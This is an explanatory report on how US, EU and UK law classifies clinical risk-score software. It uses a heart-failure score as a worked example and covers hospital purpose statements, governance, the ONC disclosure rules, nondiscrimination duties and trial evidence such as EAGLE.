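The policy is a little awkward to apply to risk scores. "Only one clinically appropriate option" makes sense for software that recommends an antibiotic, because there may be only one suitable drug. A score of 12 percent is not a treatment to choose, and FDA has not explained when showing a single score is clinically appropriate.

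The policy covers not only scores but also software that lists possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, even when it names a single diagnosis because the alternatives are highly improbable. A clinician is supposed to review and finalize the result, but software can now propose a diagnosis without FDA review, so an unregulated tool may do more than flag risk.

### Why automation bias moved to the fourth criterion

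In its 2022 guidance, FDA discussed automation bias under criterion 3. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) summarizes FDA's reasoning that highly automated software used under time pressure is more likely to replace a professional's judgment than to support it. In 2026 FDA moved both automation bias and time pressure to criterion 4. It now argues that someone who has to act urgently doesn't have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

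Counting time pressure under criterion 4 matters because enforcement discretion covers a specific output, which is a failure under criterion 3, but not a failure under criterion 4. If time pressure had counted only under criterion 3, a vendor could have argued that the new policy also covered a 24-hour prediction. Instead, FDA can stop enforcing its rules against non-urgent risk scores and continue to regulate urgent ones.

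For software to meet criterion 4, FDA recommends that it or its labeling state the intended use, intended user and patient population. The software or labeling should also list the inputs, describe in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm, and show the user any missing or unexpected data for the patient in question. A vendor may use another approach if it enables independent review.

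FDA's guidance includes an example of decision support software that counts as a medical device. The software analyzes medical records and suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, its labeling states its purpose and intended users, and its recommendations aren't urgent. It is still a device because users can't tell which parts of the record it used, whether the developers kept the training and test data separate, or which variables drove the recommendation. Many commercial risk scores could count as devices for the same reasons.

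### The heart-failure score in four uses

The table applies these rules to four ways of using the worked example. The records that go in are the same each time.

| Use | Who sees the output | Likely status | How clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting expected admissions, to plan beds and staff | Managers | Not a device, under exclusion (A) | Clear |
| Ranked list of patients to assess | Registered nurse | Probably a device that FDA does not intend to regulate, if the vendor explains the score | Unclear |
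| Alarm for an admission within 24 hours | Nurse or physician | Device that FDA regulates | Fairly clear |
| Call list | Outreach staff without a license | Not a device if the calls are administrative, otherwise possibly a regulated device | Unclear |

The law is easiest to apply when a health system uses the scores only to forecast totals. The system adds up the scores, expects about 1,000 heart-failure admissions next year, and hires accordingly. No one looks at the bus driver's score or makes a decision about the driver. Exclusion (A) covers this use almost word for word.

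The nurse's list is harder to classify because the vendor could claim either of two exclusions from regulation, and neither is certain to apply. The vendor could call the list population health management and rely on exclusion (A), which depends on a phrase that FDA has never defined. Or it could rely on exclusion (E). A registered nurse is a health care professional under FDA's definition, which covers anyone whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to administer health care. The single score would fail criterion 3, but under its new policy FDA excuses that failure if the nurse can review the basis for the score.

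One of FDA's examples, which predicts the same event as the worked example, complicates the second route. It is software for managing heart-failure patients that uses information such as daily heart rate, oxygen level and blood pressure "to predict heart failure hospitalization". FDA regards it as a device that fails criteria 3 and 4 because it gives a specific output and supports time-critical decisions.

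However, FDA's example is for people who already have heart failure, and its daily readings suggest that a clinician may need to act within days. The worked example predicts risk a year ahead, and most of the people it scores have not been diagnosed with heart failure. FDA also extends enforcement discretion to software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, so a one-year prediction of a serious event can qualify. The nurse's list probably belongs with the lung-transplant and cardiovascular examples. A version that predicted admission within 30 days would be much harder to classify, because FDA gives no cut-off between 24 hours and 90 days and no time horizon for its heart-failure example.

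FDA accepts a list of follow-up options as meeting criterion 3. In one of its examples, software uses age and daily step counts to suggest an office visit, a chest scan or a breathing test for a patient with chronic lung disease. If the heart-failure software gave the nurse a similar list for each patient, it could meet all four criteria and fall outside the device definition, even though it would be doing more. Under FDA's reading, software that gives only a risk percentage, with no follow-up options, remains a device.

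Suppose the vendor retrains the model to predict admissions within 24 hours and sends alerts to the nurse's phone. The software now closely resembles the variation of the cardiovascular example that FDA intends to regulate. Deoras said at the March briefing that alerts can qualify as non-device software if they meet all the criteria, and that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours fails criterion 4. The outcome depends on whether the user has time to consider the basis for the recommendation, and a nurse alerted that a patient may be in the hospital tomorrow probably doesn't.

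FDA regulates some products of this kind as medical devices. Its *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Adjunctive Predictive Cardiovascular Indicator* (2022) placed one type of predictive cardiovascular software in class II, the middle of three risk classes, with special controls (requirements written for that type of device).

The call list for outreach staff is the least settled of the four. Criterion 3 requires that the recommendations go to a health care professional, and an outreach worker without a license, registration or certification doesn't qualify, so exclusion (E) doesn't apply. The enforcement policy doesn't help, because it relaxes only the requirements for the form of the output. FDA states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device, but it doesn't mention employees who are neither professionals nor caregivers.

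Much then depends on what the outreach workers do. If they see only names and phone numbers, and call to offer a checkup, their work resembles scheduling, and the argument for exclusion (A) is strongest. If they see "high risk of heart failure" and follow a script to ask about swollen ankles and decide who needs a nurse today, untrained people are sorting patients by urgency, which is hard to defend as administrative work. Some states certify community health workers, but it is unclear whether FDA would count that as certification "to administer health care."

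A health system can therefore change the legal position without modifying the software if it gives the nurse's list to someone else. The vendor's intended use statement may still say "for registered nurses", but that wording protects the vendor more than the patients.

### Flags that FDA regulates as flags

Some flags are clearly medical devices, yet FDA defines them in terms that would also fit an unregulated risk flag. The best example is cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software, a class II device under 21 CFR 870.2380. AI Analytics' *FDA Medical Device Classifications* reproduces the definition, which covers software that suggests the likelihood of a cardiovascular disease "for further referral or diagnostic follow-up". The software uses non-invasive measurements from routine care to look for a single condition. It is a basis for further testing and "is not intended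 to provide diagnostic quality output".

One product in this category is Viz HCM, which analyzes ECG recordings from adults for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. According to Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2380*, it is intended for use alongside standard care and does not replace standard diagnostic methods or a full evaluation of the patient. Users are also not supposed to rule out the disease because the software found nothing, a limit that addresses the error of omission.

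FDA's *Product Classification* database lists software that flags possible cardiac amyloidosis, a buildup of abnormal protein in the heart, under the same regulation, and FDA has another entry for coronary artery disease. To sell such a product, a company must file a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), and generally show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA cleared a product called EchoNext in this category on June 8, 2026, after 126 days, according to 510k Database's *FDA Review Panel · CV*.

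FDA was clearing products of this type before it published the formal order that classifies them, "Classification of the Cardiovascular Machine Learning-Based Notification Software". The order appears under September 10, 2026, in FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), the device center's list of updates.

Much like the nurse's list, these products pick out people who may need a closer look and leave the diagnosis to a clinician. The legal difference comes largely from the inputs. FDA treats an ECG trace as a pattern, so software that analyzes one fails criterion 1. A disclaimer that a flag is not a diagnosis may be accurate and useful to staff, but it doesn't take the software out of device law.

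The type of data a tool reads is only a rough guide to how much harm its errors can do. A false flag can send a patient for the same heart scan whether it came from an ECG or claims data, and a missed patient is no better off because the software read only billing codes. One argument for Congress's line is that a clinician can check a diagnosis code or a blood pressure against the chart, while few people can see what a neural network found in an ECG. That argument is weaker when a score combines 200 items from the record.

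### Intended purpose in the EU and the UK

European law starts from a similar idea, "intended purpose". The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 defines this as the use the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material and in its clinical evaluation, so a health system's own policy about a flag is not part of it.

The heart-failure score is more likely to count as a device under the EU definition, which expressly includes software intended for the "prediction" or "prognosis" of disease and has no equivalent of exclusion (E) for software that shows a professional the basis for its recommendations. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is generally in class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it before sale. EU guidance excludes software that isn't for the benefit of individual patients, so the rules still wouldn't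 cover counting expected admissions, though they would probably cover the nurse's list.

British law is based on an older EU directive that listed diagnosis, prevention, monitoring and treatment but not prediction, so a vendor has a slightly stronger case there that a one-year risk score is not a device. But the UK regulator still treats much of the decision support that calculates a patient's risk as a device. A vendor that sells the same list in the US, Germany and the UK could face three different sets of duties.

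### Who checks an unregulated score

Critics of the 2026 guidance worry that clinicians will use risk scores that no regulator has examined. DocNotes' *Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a blog post from the day after FDA released the first version, argues that the change lets sophisticated software operate without oversight as long as its makers frame it as support, avoid real-time urgency and explain it well enough. The post agrees that clinicians should understand a recommendation, but objects that explanations will vary in quality and that automation bias is real.

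FDA recommends that vendors of these scores describe the results of their validation studies, and a careful vendor will have done some, but FDA doesn't check those studies before sale. It also has no specific recommendations on how to test whether users can review the basis for a score, as Deoras confirmed at the March briefing, though it may ask for such tests if it doubts that a product meets criterion 4. If a vendor advertises a positive predictive value of 15 percent and the true figure at a hospital with younger patients is 8 percent, the hospital will have to find that out for itself. Premarket review would not fully solve this problem, because the vendor's study population may not resemble the hospital's patients, but someone independent of the vendor would at least read the study before the product was sold.

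Critics reply that FDA should never have regulated many of these products. According to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana objected in April 2024 that the 2022 guidance departed from the terms of the Cures Act. Oriel STAT A MATRIX, a training and consulting firm, reports that many in the industry similarly thought FDA had narrowed the exclusion further than Congress intended.

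The text of the statute partly supports this reply. Criterion 3 refers to "supporting or providing recommendations" and does not require several options or bar a specific one. FDA added that condition by interpretation. A vendor still has to argue that a percentage is a recommendation, or supports one, which is not obvious. The 2026 guidance resolves neither side's complaint, because FDA kept its narrow reading of the statute, which the industry disputes, but stopped enforcing the result, which worries the critics.

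FDA may later draw the line differently. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a framework in which risk depends partly on how far the software directs or takes action. The lower-risk example is a "non-directive" risk score for a future cardiovascular event, and the higher-risk example is directing a patient to seek emergency care. The discussion paper notes that there may be a continuum between the two. On such a scale, the nurse's bare percentage would rank as less risky than a list of suggested tests, the reverse of how criterion 3 treats them.

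Evidence on harm from software outside the device rules is limited. The Cures Act requires a federal report every two years on the benefits and risks of the excluded functions, and the fourth, in December 2024, found more benefits than risks. Hall Render's *FDA Requests Input on Non-Device Software Functions and Patient Safety* (2026) notes that FDA acknowledged in the report that adverse events may be underrepresented, because makers of non-device software have no duty to report them. Such reports are the usual way to learn about harms, so a finding of few known harms is weak reassurance.

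On July 14, 2026, FDA asked the public for evidence for the next report, with a deadline of August 13. The topics listed by Bass, Berry & Sims include user training, when staff should escalate a concern, oversight of software recommendations, and monitoring for alert fatigue or overreliance. The American Hospital Association replied on the last day on behalf of nearly 5,000 member organizations (*AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input*, 2026). As of September 24, FDA's list of updates did not include a resulting report. Counting from the date of the Act, the report is due by December 13, 2026.

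Congress asked for a study of functions that are not devices, so even a thorough report could miss the nurse's list. If the list fails criterion 3 and exclusion (A) doesn't cover it, it is legally a device that FDA has chosen to leave alone. The list could then be left out of the study and also go without premarket review.

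## How a health system writes down what a flag is for

A vendor's statement of intended use describes the uses the vendor had in mind when it sold the software, but it can't specify who in a particular clinic will open the list of flagged patients or what they will do next. A health system therefore needs its own purpose statement, which sets out what a flag is for, what staff may do after seeing one, and which uses the organization forbids.

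The statement below is for the heart-failure score. In this version of the example, registered nurses get the list and phone patients. The table adds invented details, including a threshold of 8 percent and conditions for switching the tool off.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event and time window | Unplanned hospital admission for heart failure within 12 months of the score date |
| Eligible patients | Adults registered with our primary care clinics, about 100,000 people, except anyone in the hospital or in hospice care |
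| Users | Registered nurses on the outreach team |
| Decision informed | Which patients to phone first |
| Permitted next steps | Read the chart, phone the patient, ask about symptoms, offer a clinic visit. Report urgent symptoms to a physician the same day. |
| Forbidden uses | Recording a diagnosis. Starting, changing or stopping treatment. Approving or refusing coverage. Disciplining staff or rating their work. |
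| Threshold and false flags | A score of 8 percent or more. Expect about 2,000 flags per yearly run, about 1,700 of them for people who will have no such admission. |
| No flag | Does not rule out heart failure. About 700 of the year's 1,000 admissions will be among unflagged patients. Assess symptoms as if the score did not exist. |
| Owners | Director of primary care nursing (use) and head of analytics (model) |
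| Review | Twelve months after approval, and before any change to the model, threshold, users or purpose |
| Switch off if | The incoming records are incomplete, a run flags fewer than 1,500 or more than 2,500 people, or fewer than 10 percent of flagged patients have an admission within the year. Nurses then work from the list of recent heart-failure discharges. |

### What each line does

"Heart-failure risk" could mean the chance that a patient has the condition today, will develop it, or will be hospitalized for it. The first line specifies which meaning applies. The time window also affects how quickly nurses need to work. They can work through a 12-month list over several weeks, but a 24-hour prediction would need someone on duty at night, and the FDA would probably regulate it.

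The line on eligible patients limits the flag to people for whom the numbers further down are valid. Those numbers would be badly wrong for the patients of a heart clinic. The exclusions also prevent staff from calling hospice patients about a checkup.

A flag's written purpose should name a specific group of users, such as "registered nurses on the outreach team", which a manager can train and an auditor can count. "Clinical staff" is too vague for either. The purpose should also name a specific decision that the score can change, such as which patients the nurses phone each morning. "Improving heart-failure care" is too broad because it is an aim rather than a decision someone makes on a particular day.

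The permitted steps determine how much staff time a false flag takes. If reading a chart and calling the patient takes half an hour, 2,000 flags take 1,000 hours, more than half of a full-time nurse's year. Staff would spend about 850 of those hours on people who would not have been admitted even without the call. Some of these calls will still help, such as by finding a lapsed prescription.

Someone might plausibly try each of the forbidden uses. A physician might copy the flag into the chart as a diagnosis, much as English practices did with the frailty index, and an insurer's reviewer might cite a low score when refusing a scan. The reason for banning the flag's use in discipline is less obvious. A manager could reprimand a nurse for deciding that a flagged patient didn't need a visit. Most such decisions will look right afterwards, because 85 percent of flagged patients have no admission,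 but a nurse who has to defend every one may stop making them.

False flags appear as a count because percentages can make the software look more accurate than it is. A vendor could truthfully advertise a specificity of 98 percent for this score, and few nurses would guess from that figure that 17 of every 20 flagged patients won't be admitted. The line on missing flags serves the same purpose for the opposite error, patients who are admitted without having been flagged.

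The statement has two owners because few people know both the clinic and the model. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a white paper from Duke University's health policy institute and Duke Health, describes a similar split between a "business owner", who knows the clinical workflow, and a "technology owner", who knows the tool. It recommends an internal technology owner even for vendor-supplied software, and a formal handover when an owner changes jobs.

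If the positive predictive value is really 15 percent, chance alone will usually keep a year's result between about 13.4 and 16.6 percent, so a fall to 10 percent would mean that something had changed. One possible cause is that the nurses' calls are preventing admissions. If they prevented 60 of the expected 300, the figure would fall to 12 percent even though the software was no less accurate. The owners should therefore look separately at flagged patients whom the nurses never reached, although people who don't answer the phone may differ from those who do.

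A yearly result also arrives too late to catch a sudden fault. The checks on missing records and the number of flags can stop a bad list before anyone uses it. Joyce and colleagues recommend planning a substitute workflow so that switching off a tool doesn't disrupt care.

### How a vague statement fails

Suppose the health system had written this instead: "Our AI tool identifies patients at high risk of heart failure and supports clinical decision-making. It does not replace clinical judgment." This is all true, and a committee could approve it quickly.

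The software then flags the retired bus driver. A physician reads "high risk of heart failure" and adds heart failure to the driver's list of conditions, reasonably considering this clinical judgment. Next, an analyst lowers the threshold, and the software flags 10,000 people instead of 2,000. A clinic manager can't find enough nurses for the longer list and gives it to unlicensed outreach workers. Nobody has violated the statement, because it doesn't define "high risk", name any users or forbid anything.

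The full statement would have stopped all three. A useful test for each line is whether an auditor could describe a chart entry or log record that would violate it. "Does not replace clinical judgment" fails because anyone who followed the flag can say they also used their judgment.

A precise statement is harder to maintain, because someone has to update the numbers whenever the threshold changes. No list of permitted steps can cover every phone call either, so the statement should limit only what staff may do because of a flag, not what they may do because of what a patient tells them. If the driver reports waking up breathless at night, the nurse is acting on a symptom, and ordinary nursing rules apply.

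### Making the statement stick

Enforcement starts with a committee that can refuse a tool. Joyce and colleagues recommend that a deployment team propose the tool and write the plan for managing its risks, and that a separate governance team question the plan and report to the committee. The two teams should share no members if possible. A tool should run only after it has been approved and entered in a searchable inventory, which lists each tool's purpose, intended users, conditions of use and accountable person.

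One example is Bryan Health, where a central workgroup first decides whether a proposed tool needs a full review. If it does, five subgroups each apply their own 12-question assessment, one each for clinical matters, information technology and security, law and compliance, quality, and data analytics. The workgroup then combines the results into one risk profile. The first step matters because 60 questions would be excessive for a tool that only tidies up meeting notes.

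Few nurses will reread the statement before each call, so its main limits should appear on the screen. For the bus driver, the screen could read: "About 12 in 100 patients with similar records had a heart-failure admission within a year. This is not a diagnosis. Ask about symptoms." A red banner reading "HEART FAILURE: HIGH RISK" would take less space, but staff could easily mistake it for a diagnosis, which the statement rules out. FDA's labeling advice also favors stating the intended use, but it doesn't establish whether such wording changes what staff do.

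Access controls are more dependable than wording because they keep people from opening scores they might misuse. Record software can often support this. The certification criteria in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) include a function that lets a limited set of designated users configure decision support by role. The health system in the example could show scores to the outreach nurses and hide them from billing staff, schedulers and the department that handles insurers' requests. Scores could still leak, since anyone with access can export a list to a spreadsheet and email it.

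It is harder to decide whether the score should enter the permanent record. A score in the chart can remain there after the threshold and model version have changed and the staff who understood it have left, and it goes to other hospitals and insurers with the rest of the record. But if the health system deletes scores, nobody can later establish what a nurse saw on the day of a call. A sensible compromise is to store each score, with its date and model version, in a log outside the chart, and to have nurses chart only what they did and learned: "Outreach call. Reports swollen ankles for two weeks. Visit booked for Thursday." Patients may still be able to see the score, because federal privacy rules generally let them see records that a provider uses to make decisions about them.

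Training can be short if it uses cases. A nurse might practice with a flagged patient who feels fine, an unflagged patient who is breathless, and a flagged patient whose chart shows that a cardiologist ruled out heart failure last month. The unflagged patient deserves the most time, because nothing on the screen will prompt the nurse to act.

Audits then compare actual use with the statement. One search could find patients who received a heart-failure code soon after a flag, with no visit, scan or blood test in between, which could mean that staff copied the flag into the chart. Another could compare the job titles of everyone who opened a score with the users listed in the statement. The error of omission is harder to find because it often leaves no entry. Auditors could sample unflagged patients hospitalized with heart failure and check whether any had called a clinic with symptoms beforehand.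 Joyce and colleagues recommend retraining staff who misuse a tool and removing access for serious misuse.

A new use needs its own approval even if the software stays the same. If the pharmacy asks for the heart-failure list to decide whose prescriptions to review, the users, the decision, the next steps and the consequences of a false flag all change. The committee can reuse the description of the model but little else. Staff often have sensible reasons for these requests, and the committee should be able to answer within weeks because delays encourage people to share the list informally.

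### Duke Health's label and safety reports

In 2020, Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke Health, an academic health system in North Carolina, published one of the best-known formats for this information. "Model Facts" is a label of about one page for clinicians who use a predictive model. It covers what the model predicts, for whom and from which data, how well it performed, how to use it, when not to use it, and when to stop using it. Their example was a label for Sepsis Watch, Duke's software for spotting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

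In the label's example of appropriate use, the model identifies a patient as at high risk of sepsis, a nurse discusses the patient with the emergency physician, and they agree that the patient doesn't need treatment for sepsis. With this example, Sendak and colleagues make clear that disagreeing with the model is a normal way to use it. The label also warns that the model is not a diagnostic.

Model Facts is mostly about the model, but a purpose statement also has to cover the organization around it. Duke Health covers this through its governance program. According to Joyce and colleagues, each tool has a clinical owner and a model owner, and a system-wide policy explains how to report safety problems involving AI. Users are supposed to learn about a tool's known risks before they start using it and get updates afterwards.

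Duke added an AI marker to the safety reporting system that staff already used, so that a nurse who reports a problem doesn't need a second form. When a report has the marker, a clinical reviewer, a central monitor from the AI governance team and the tool's two owners join the usual safety review. The clinical reviewer documents the severity, the root cause and the potential for harm, including in cases where someone caught the error in time. The owners then have to fix the problem. Complaints that aren't about safety, such as one about a list that doesn't fit the nurses' routine, go into a separate repository, and dashboards track both kinds of report by tool and location.

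This is a strong design for errors that somebody notices. It depends on someone recognizing that AI played a part, but Joyce and colleagues acknowledge that patients mostly can't see these tools and staff may not know about them either. If the bus driver had no flag, never got a call and arrived at the hospital six months later, probably nobody would file a report about the heart-failure score. Only a planned check of unflagged patients would find such cases. The account also comes partly from Duke's own governance staff and gives no figures on how many problems the system has caught.

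### The coalition's checklists and the Joint Commission's guidance

A hospital without Duke's staff can use a published process. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry-led group that includes health systems and technology companies, has published checklists for the life of a tool. The version in its *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024) has checkpoints at the end of planning, before a small pilot, before full deployment, and at regular intervals after deployment.

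At each checkpoint, a "Reporter" collects evidence for a series of yes-or-no questions, and a "Reviewer", ideally from outside the organization, decides whether the evidence is good enough. In the document's hypothetical example of a score for asthma attacks in children, the Reporter writes that emergency admissions fell overall after the tool was introduced, but that Black patients had more of them than the majority group at the same threshold. The Reviewer marks the item "Partial" and asks which threshold the team chose and why, which is useful only if someone wrote the threshold down.

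The checklist also asks a licensed clinician to rate the tool's clinical risk from I to IV, using a grid that an international group of device regulators published in 2014. The rating depends on how serious the condition is and on what the output is for. For a serious condition, software that informs clinical management gets level I, software that drives it gets level II, and software that treats or diagnoses gets level III.

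If heart failure a year ahead counts as serious, the nurses' list is at level I or II. Level II is the safer reading, because the regulators' definition of "driving" care includes triage, which is close to choosing whom to phone. If physicians start treating flags as diagnoses, the software belongs at level III, even though its code hasn't changed. A committee that rated the tool on the vague statement could not tell which of the three levels applied.

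The coalition doesn't prescribe who fills which role, and it doesn't expect every hospital to carry out every practice. Its questions came from a survey and discussions among its members, who kept items that at least half of respondents rated "Extremely Important" or that later discussion raised to that level. This consensus is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't show that hospitals using the checklist harm fewer patients.

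The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the coalition jointly published voluntary guidance in September 2025. It has seven parts: policies and governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. Joyce and colleagues note that the guidance's definition of a safety event includes unsafe recommendations, declining performance and near misses. This broad definition suits risk flags because it would include a flag that misleads a nurse, even if the nurse then catches the mistake.

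The two organizations planned to follow the guidance with detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification. Hospitals take guidance from an accreditor more seriously than a coalition's checklist, since they may expect voluntary advice to become a requirement. But the guidance had not produced a common standard by March 2026, when Joyce and colleagues wrote that there were "no widely adopted organizational practices and procedures" for keeping patients safe when hospitals use clinical AI.

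### The federal disclosure rule

An accurate purpose statement depends on information that largely belongs to the vendor. For almost two years, a federal rule known as HTI-1 has required some vendors to disclose it. ONC, the federal health technology office, certifies electronic record software. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programs. More than 96 percent of hospitals and 78 percent of office-based physicians use certified products, according to a summary by the law firm Mintz, *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

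Since January 2025, certified software that comes with a predictive tool has had to make 31 "source attributes" available in plain language. People often call this set of attributes a model card. The table compares ONC's list of them with the parts of the purpose statement.

| Part of the purpose statement | What HTI-1 required from the vendor |
|---|---|
| Event and time window | A description of the output and its type, such as a prediction |
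| Eligible patients | The intended patient population |
| Users | The intended users |
| Decision informed | The intended role, such as informing or replacing clinical management |
| Permitted next steps | Nothing specific |
| Forbidden uses | Cautions about inappropriate uses and settings |
| Threshold and false flags | Measures of validity, but not the hospital's own threshold |
| No flag | Nothing specific |
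| Owners | Contact details for the developer only |
| Review | The developer's schedule for updates |
| Switch off if | Nothing specific |

Even a complete model card would have left the hospital to write about half of its purpose statement. Many cards could also be incomplete, because if a vendor had no results from outside data, no studies of patient outcomes and no test on local patients, the software only had to indicate that the information wasn't available. A committee would want these items most before buying the heart-failure score.

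HTI-1 required record vendors to fill in the card only for tools they supplied as part of their certified product. Vendors also had to analyze and reduce those tools' risks, such as unfairness, unreliability and poor security. For a score that a hospital built itself or bought from another company, the record software had to provide fields for the attributes, but HTI-1 didn't require anyone to fill them in. Many population risk scores could fall into this gap.

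ONC's HTI-5 rule, released on October 26, 2026, removes the model cards for predictive tools and the duty to manage those tools' risks. Vendors still have to comply until the removal takes effect on December 28. The rule cuts 14 of the certification program's 60 criteria and revises seven others, including the one on decision support. ONC had proposed cutting 34, according to the law firm Reed Smith. It dropped many of those cuts after public comments but still removed the model cards.

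### Why ONC removed the label, and what critics reply

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a critical commentary, summarizes ONC's reasons: that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination. According to Reed Smith, ONC had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI in its proposal. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), argues more generally that vendors with fewer requirements will have more time for what health care providers need.

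*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the government estimates the whole rule will save $1.55 billion, the present value of about $108 million a year continuing indefinitely. This is not an estimate of what the model cards cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors of health record software, welcomed the rule in a statement that didn't mention the cards.

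A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the label. Some argued that clinicians were never its main readers. A hospital's purchasing, safety and governance teams have reason to look up how a vendor tested its model, both before the tool goes live and when something goes wrong, while a nurse in the middle of a shift does not. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but removed the requirement.

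The critics have the better argument on this point, though ONC had reason to judge the label by how clinicians used it. In its leaflet *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), ONC urged clinicians to ask their leaders and vendors to "show me the source attributes!" If few clinicians did so, that is a fair sign that the label failed at the bedside, but not that committees had no use for it. Nonalgorithmic doesn't provide evidence of how often committees read the cards or what they did differently as a result, which would strengthen the critics' case.

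ONC's argument that other agencies cover safety is weak for scores like the one in the worked example, because FDA probably doesn't intend to regulate the nurses' list and only recommends that vendors disclose much of the same information.

### What to put in the contract

HTI-5 doesn't forbid model cards, and vendors that have already built them may keep them. But a card that nobody has to update can become misleading as the model changes. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and to require them again with every model update. For the heart-failure score, a contract should secure at least the following:

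- The exact outcome the model learned to predict, because a score that the vendor sells as a measure of need may really predict cost.
- Every input that measures or stands in for race, sex, age or disability.
- Positive predictive value and sensitivity at several thresholds, with a description of the patients in the study.
- The right to test the score on the hospital's own past records before any nurse sees it.
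- Notice before any update that could change scores, and before the vendor adds AI to a product the hospital already uses.
- Logs that the hospital can export, with the user, date, score and model version.
- A named contact for safety problems, and a deadline for a reply.

ONC's criteria require certified software to export feedback on rule-based decision support, including the action taken, the user, the date and the location. That requirement has never covered predictive tools, so even under HTI-1 a hospital could have had a full model card but no record of what its staff did with the scores.

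After December 28, no federal certification rule will require vendors to keep monitoring their predictive tools, so the contract should also specify who will. If the vendor won't, the hospital needs an analyst to compare scores with outcomes, and many small hospitals can't afford one. Small hospitals also have less power to insist on terms that a vendor doesn't usually offer. The Coalition for Health AI publishes a model card template that closely follows HTI-1's categories, and small hospitals could save some effort by all asking for the same template.

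### The duty to look for discrimination

Health systems themselves still have one federal duty. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation under it, 45 CFR 92.210, applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include software and paper methods that support clinical decisions. Since May 2025, health systems have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

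HTI-5 does not remove the nondiscrimination duty. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 regulation that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, but the duty still covers race, age and the other listed characteristics. In November 2026, Nonalgorithmic described the nondiscrimination rule as the only remaining federal minimum standard for the many tools that fall outside FDA's device review.

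Almost any population risk score uses age, so the regulation covers the heart-failure score when nurses use it to choose patients for assessment. It doesn't require the health system to remove age, which is a legitimate predictor of heart failure. When the government issued the regulation, it said that whether an organization had made "reasonable efforts" could depend on its size and resources, what the developer had disclosed, whether staff used the tool as the developer intended, and whether the organization had a process for evaluating its tools. A purpose statement backed by an audit would help with the last two. The government also said the regulation doesn't cover tools for administrative tasks such as scheduling, though section 1557's general ban on discrimination still applies to them.

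HTI-5 makes this duty harder to meet. The model cards showed whether a tool used race, ethnicity, sex or date of birth, and ONC had promoted them partly as a way to comply with the nondiscrimination rule. A hospital now has to get the list of inputs from the vendor by contract, or risk having little evidence that it made a reasonable effort.

A list of inputs is also only a first step. The commercial algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race as an input, so a health system that only checked its tools for race would have missed the algorithm's bias against Black patients.

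## What may follow a flag in patient care, and what trials found

Under the purpose statement for the heart-failure score, a nurse may phone the retired bus driver, ask about symptoms and offer a clinic visit. Most next steps short of treatment are a test that can confirm or rule out a condition, a conversation in which a clinician assesses the patient, or an offer of extra support. The driver might get a heart scan, a call about breathlessness, or a place in a program for people likely to need hospital care.

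Researchers have studied all three in real health systems. The studies differed widely in what staff had to do after seeing a flag, and this seems to matter at least as much as the software's accuracy.

### A confirming test: the EAGLE trial

Ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. A low ejection fraction means a weak heart, and it can precede the symptoms of heart failure by years. Drugs help, but a clinician needs an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, to make the diagnosis. The EAGLE trial tested software that uses an ordinary ECG to estimate whether a patient's ejection fraction is low.

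*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports the main results of a trial that randomly divided 120 primary care teams into two groups. Over about eight months, 22,641 of the teams' adult patients with no known heart failure had an ECG as part of routine care. AI software analyzed every ECG and flagged 6 percent of patients in each group, but only clinicians in one group saw its results.

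When the software flagged a patient, the clinician got an email suggesting that they consider an echocardiogram. The decision was the clinician's, but those who neither ordered the test nor gave a reason for declining got follow-up emails, according to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* (Barry, Zhu and colleagues, 2022).

| Flagged patients | Clinicians saw the flag | Clinicians did not see it |
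|---|---|---|
| Number | 692 | 664 |
| Had an echocardiogram | 49.6% | 38.1% |
| New diagnosis of low ejection fraction within 90 days | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| Diagnoses per 100 patients scanned (calculated) | About 39 | About 38 |

For every 100 flagged patients, showing clinicians the flag led to 11 to 12 more scans and 5 more diagnoses. The extra scans led to a diagnosis about as often as the ones clinicians would have ordered anyway. Among all patients, flagged or not, the total number of scans barely changed, but 2.1 percent got a new diagnosis when clinicians could see the results, compared with 1.6 percent when they couldn't, or about one extra diagnosis per 200 ECGs.

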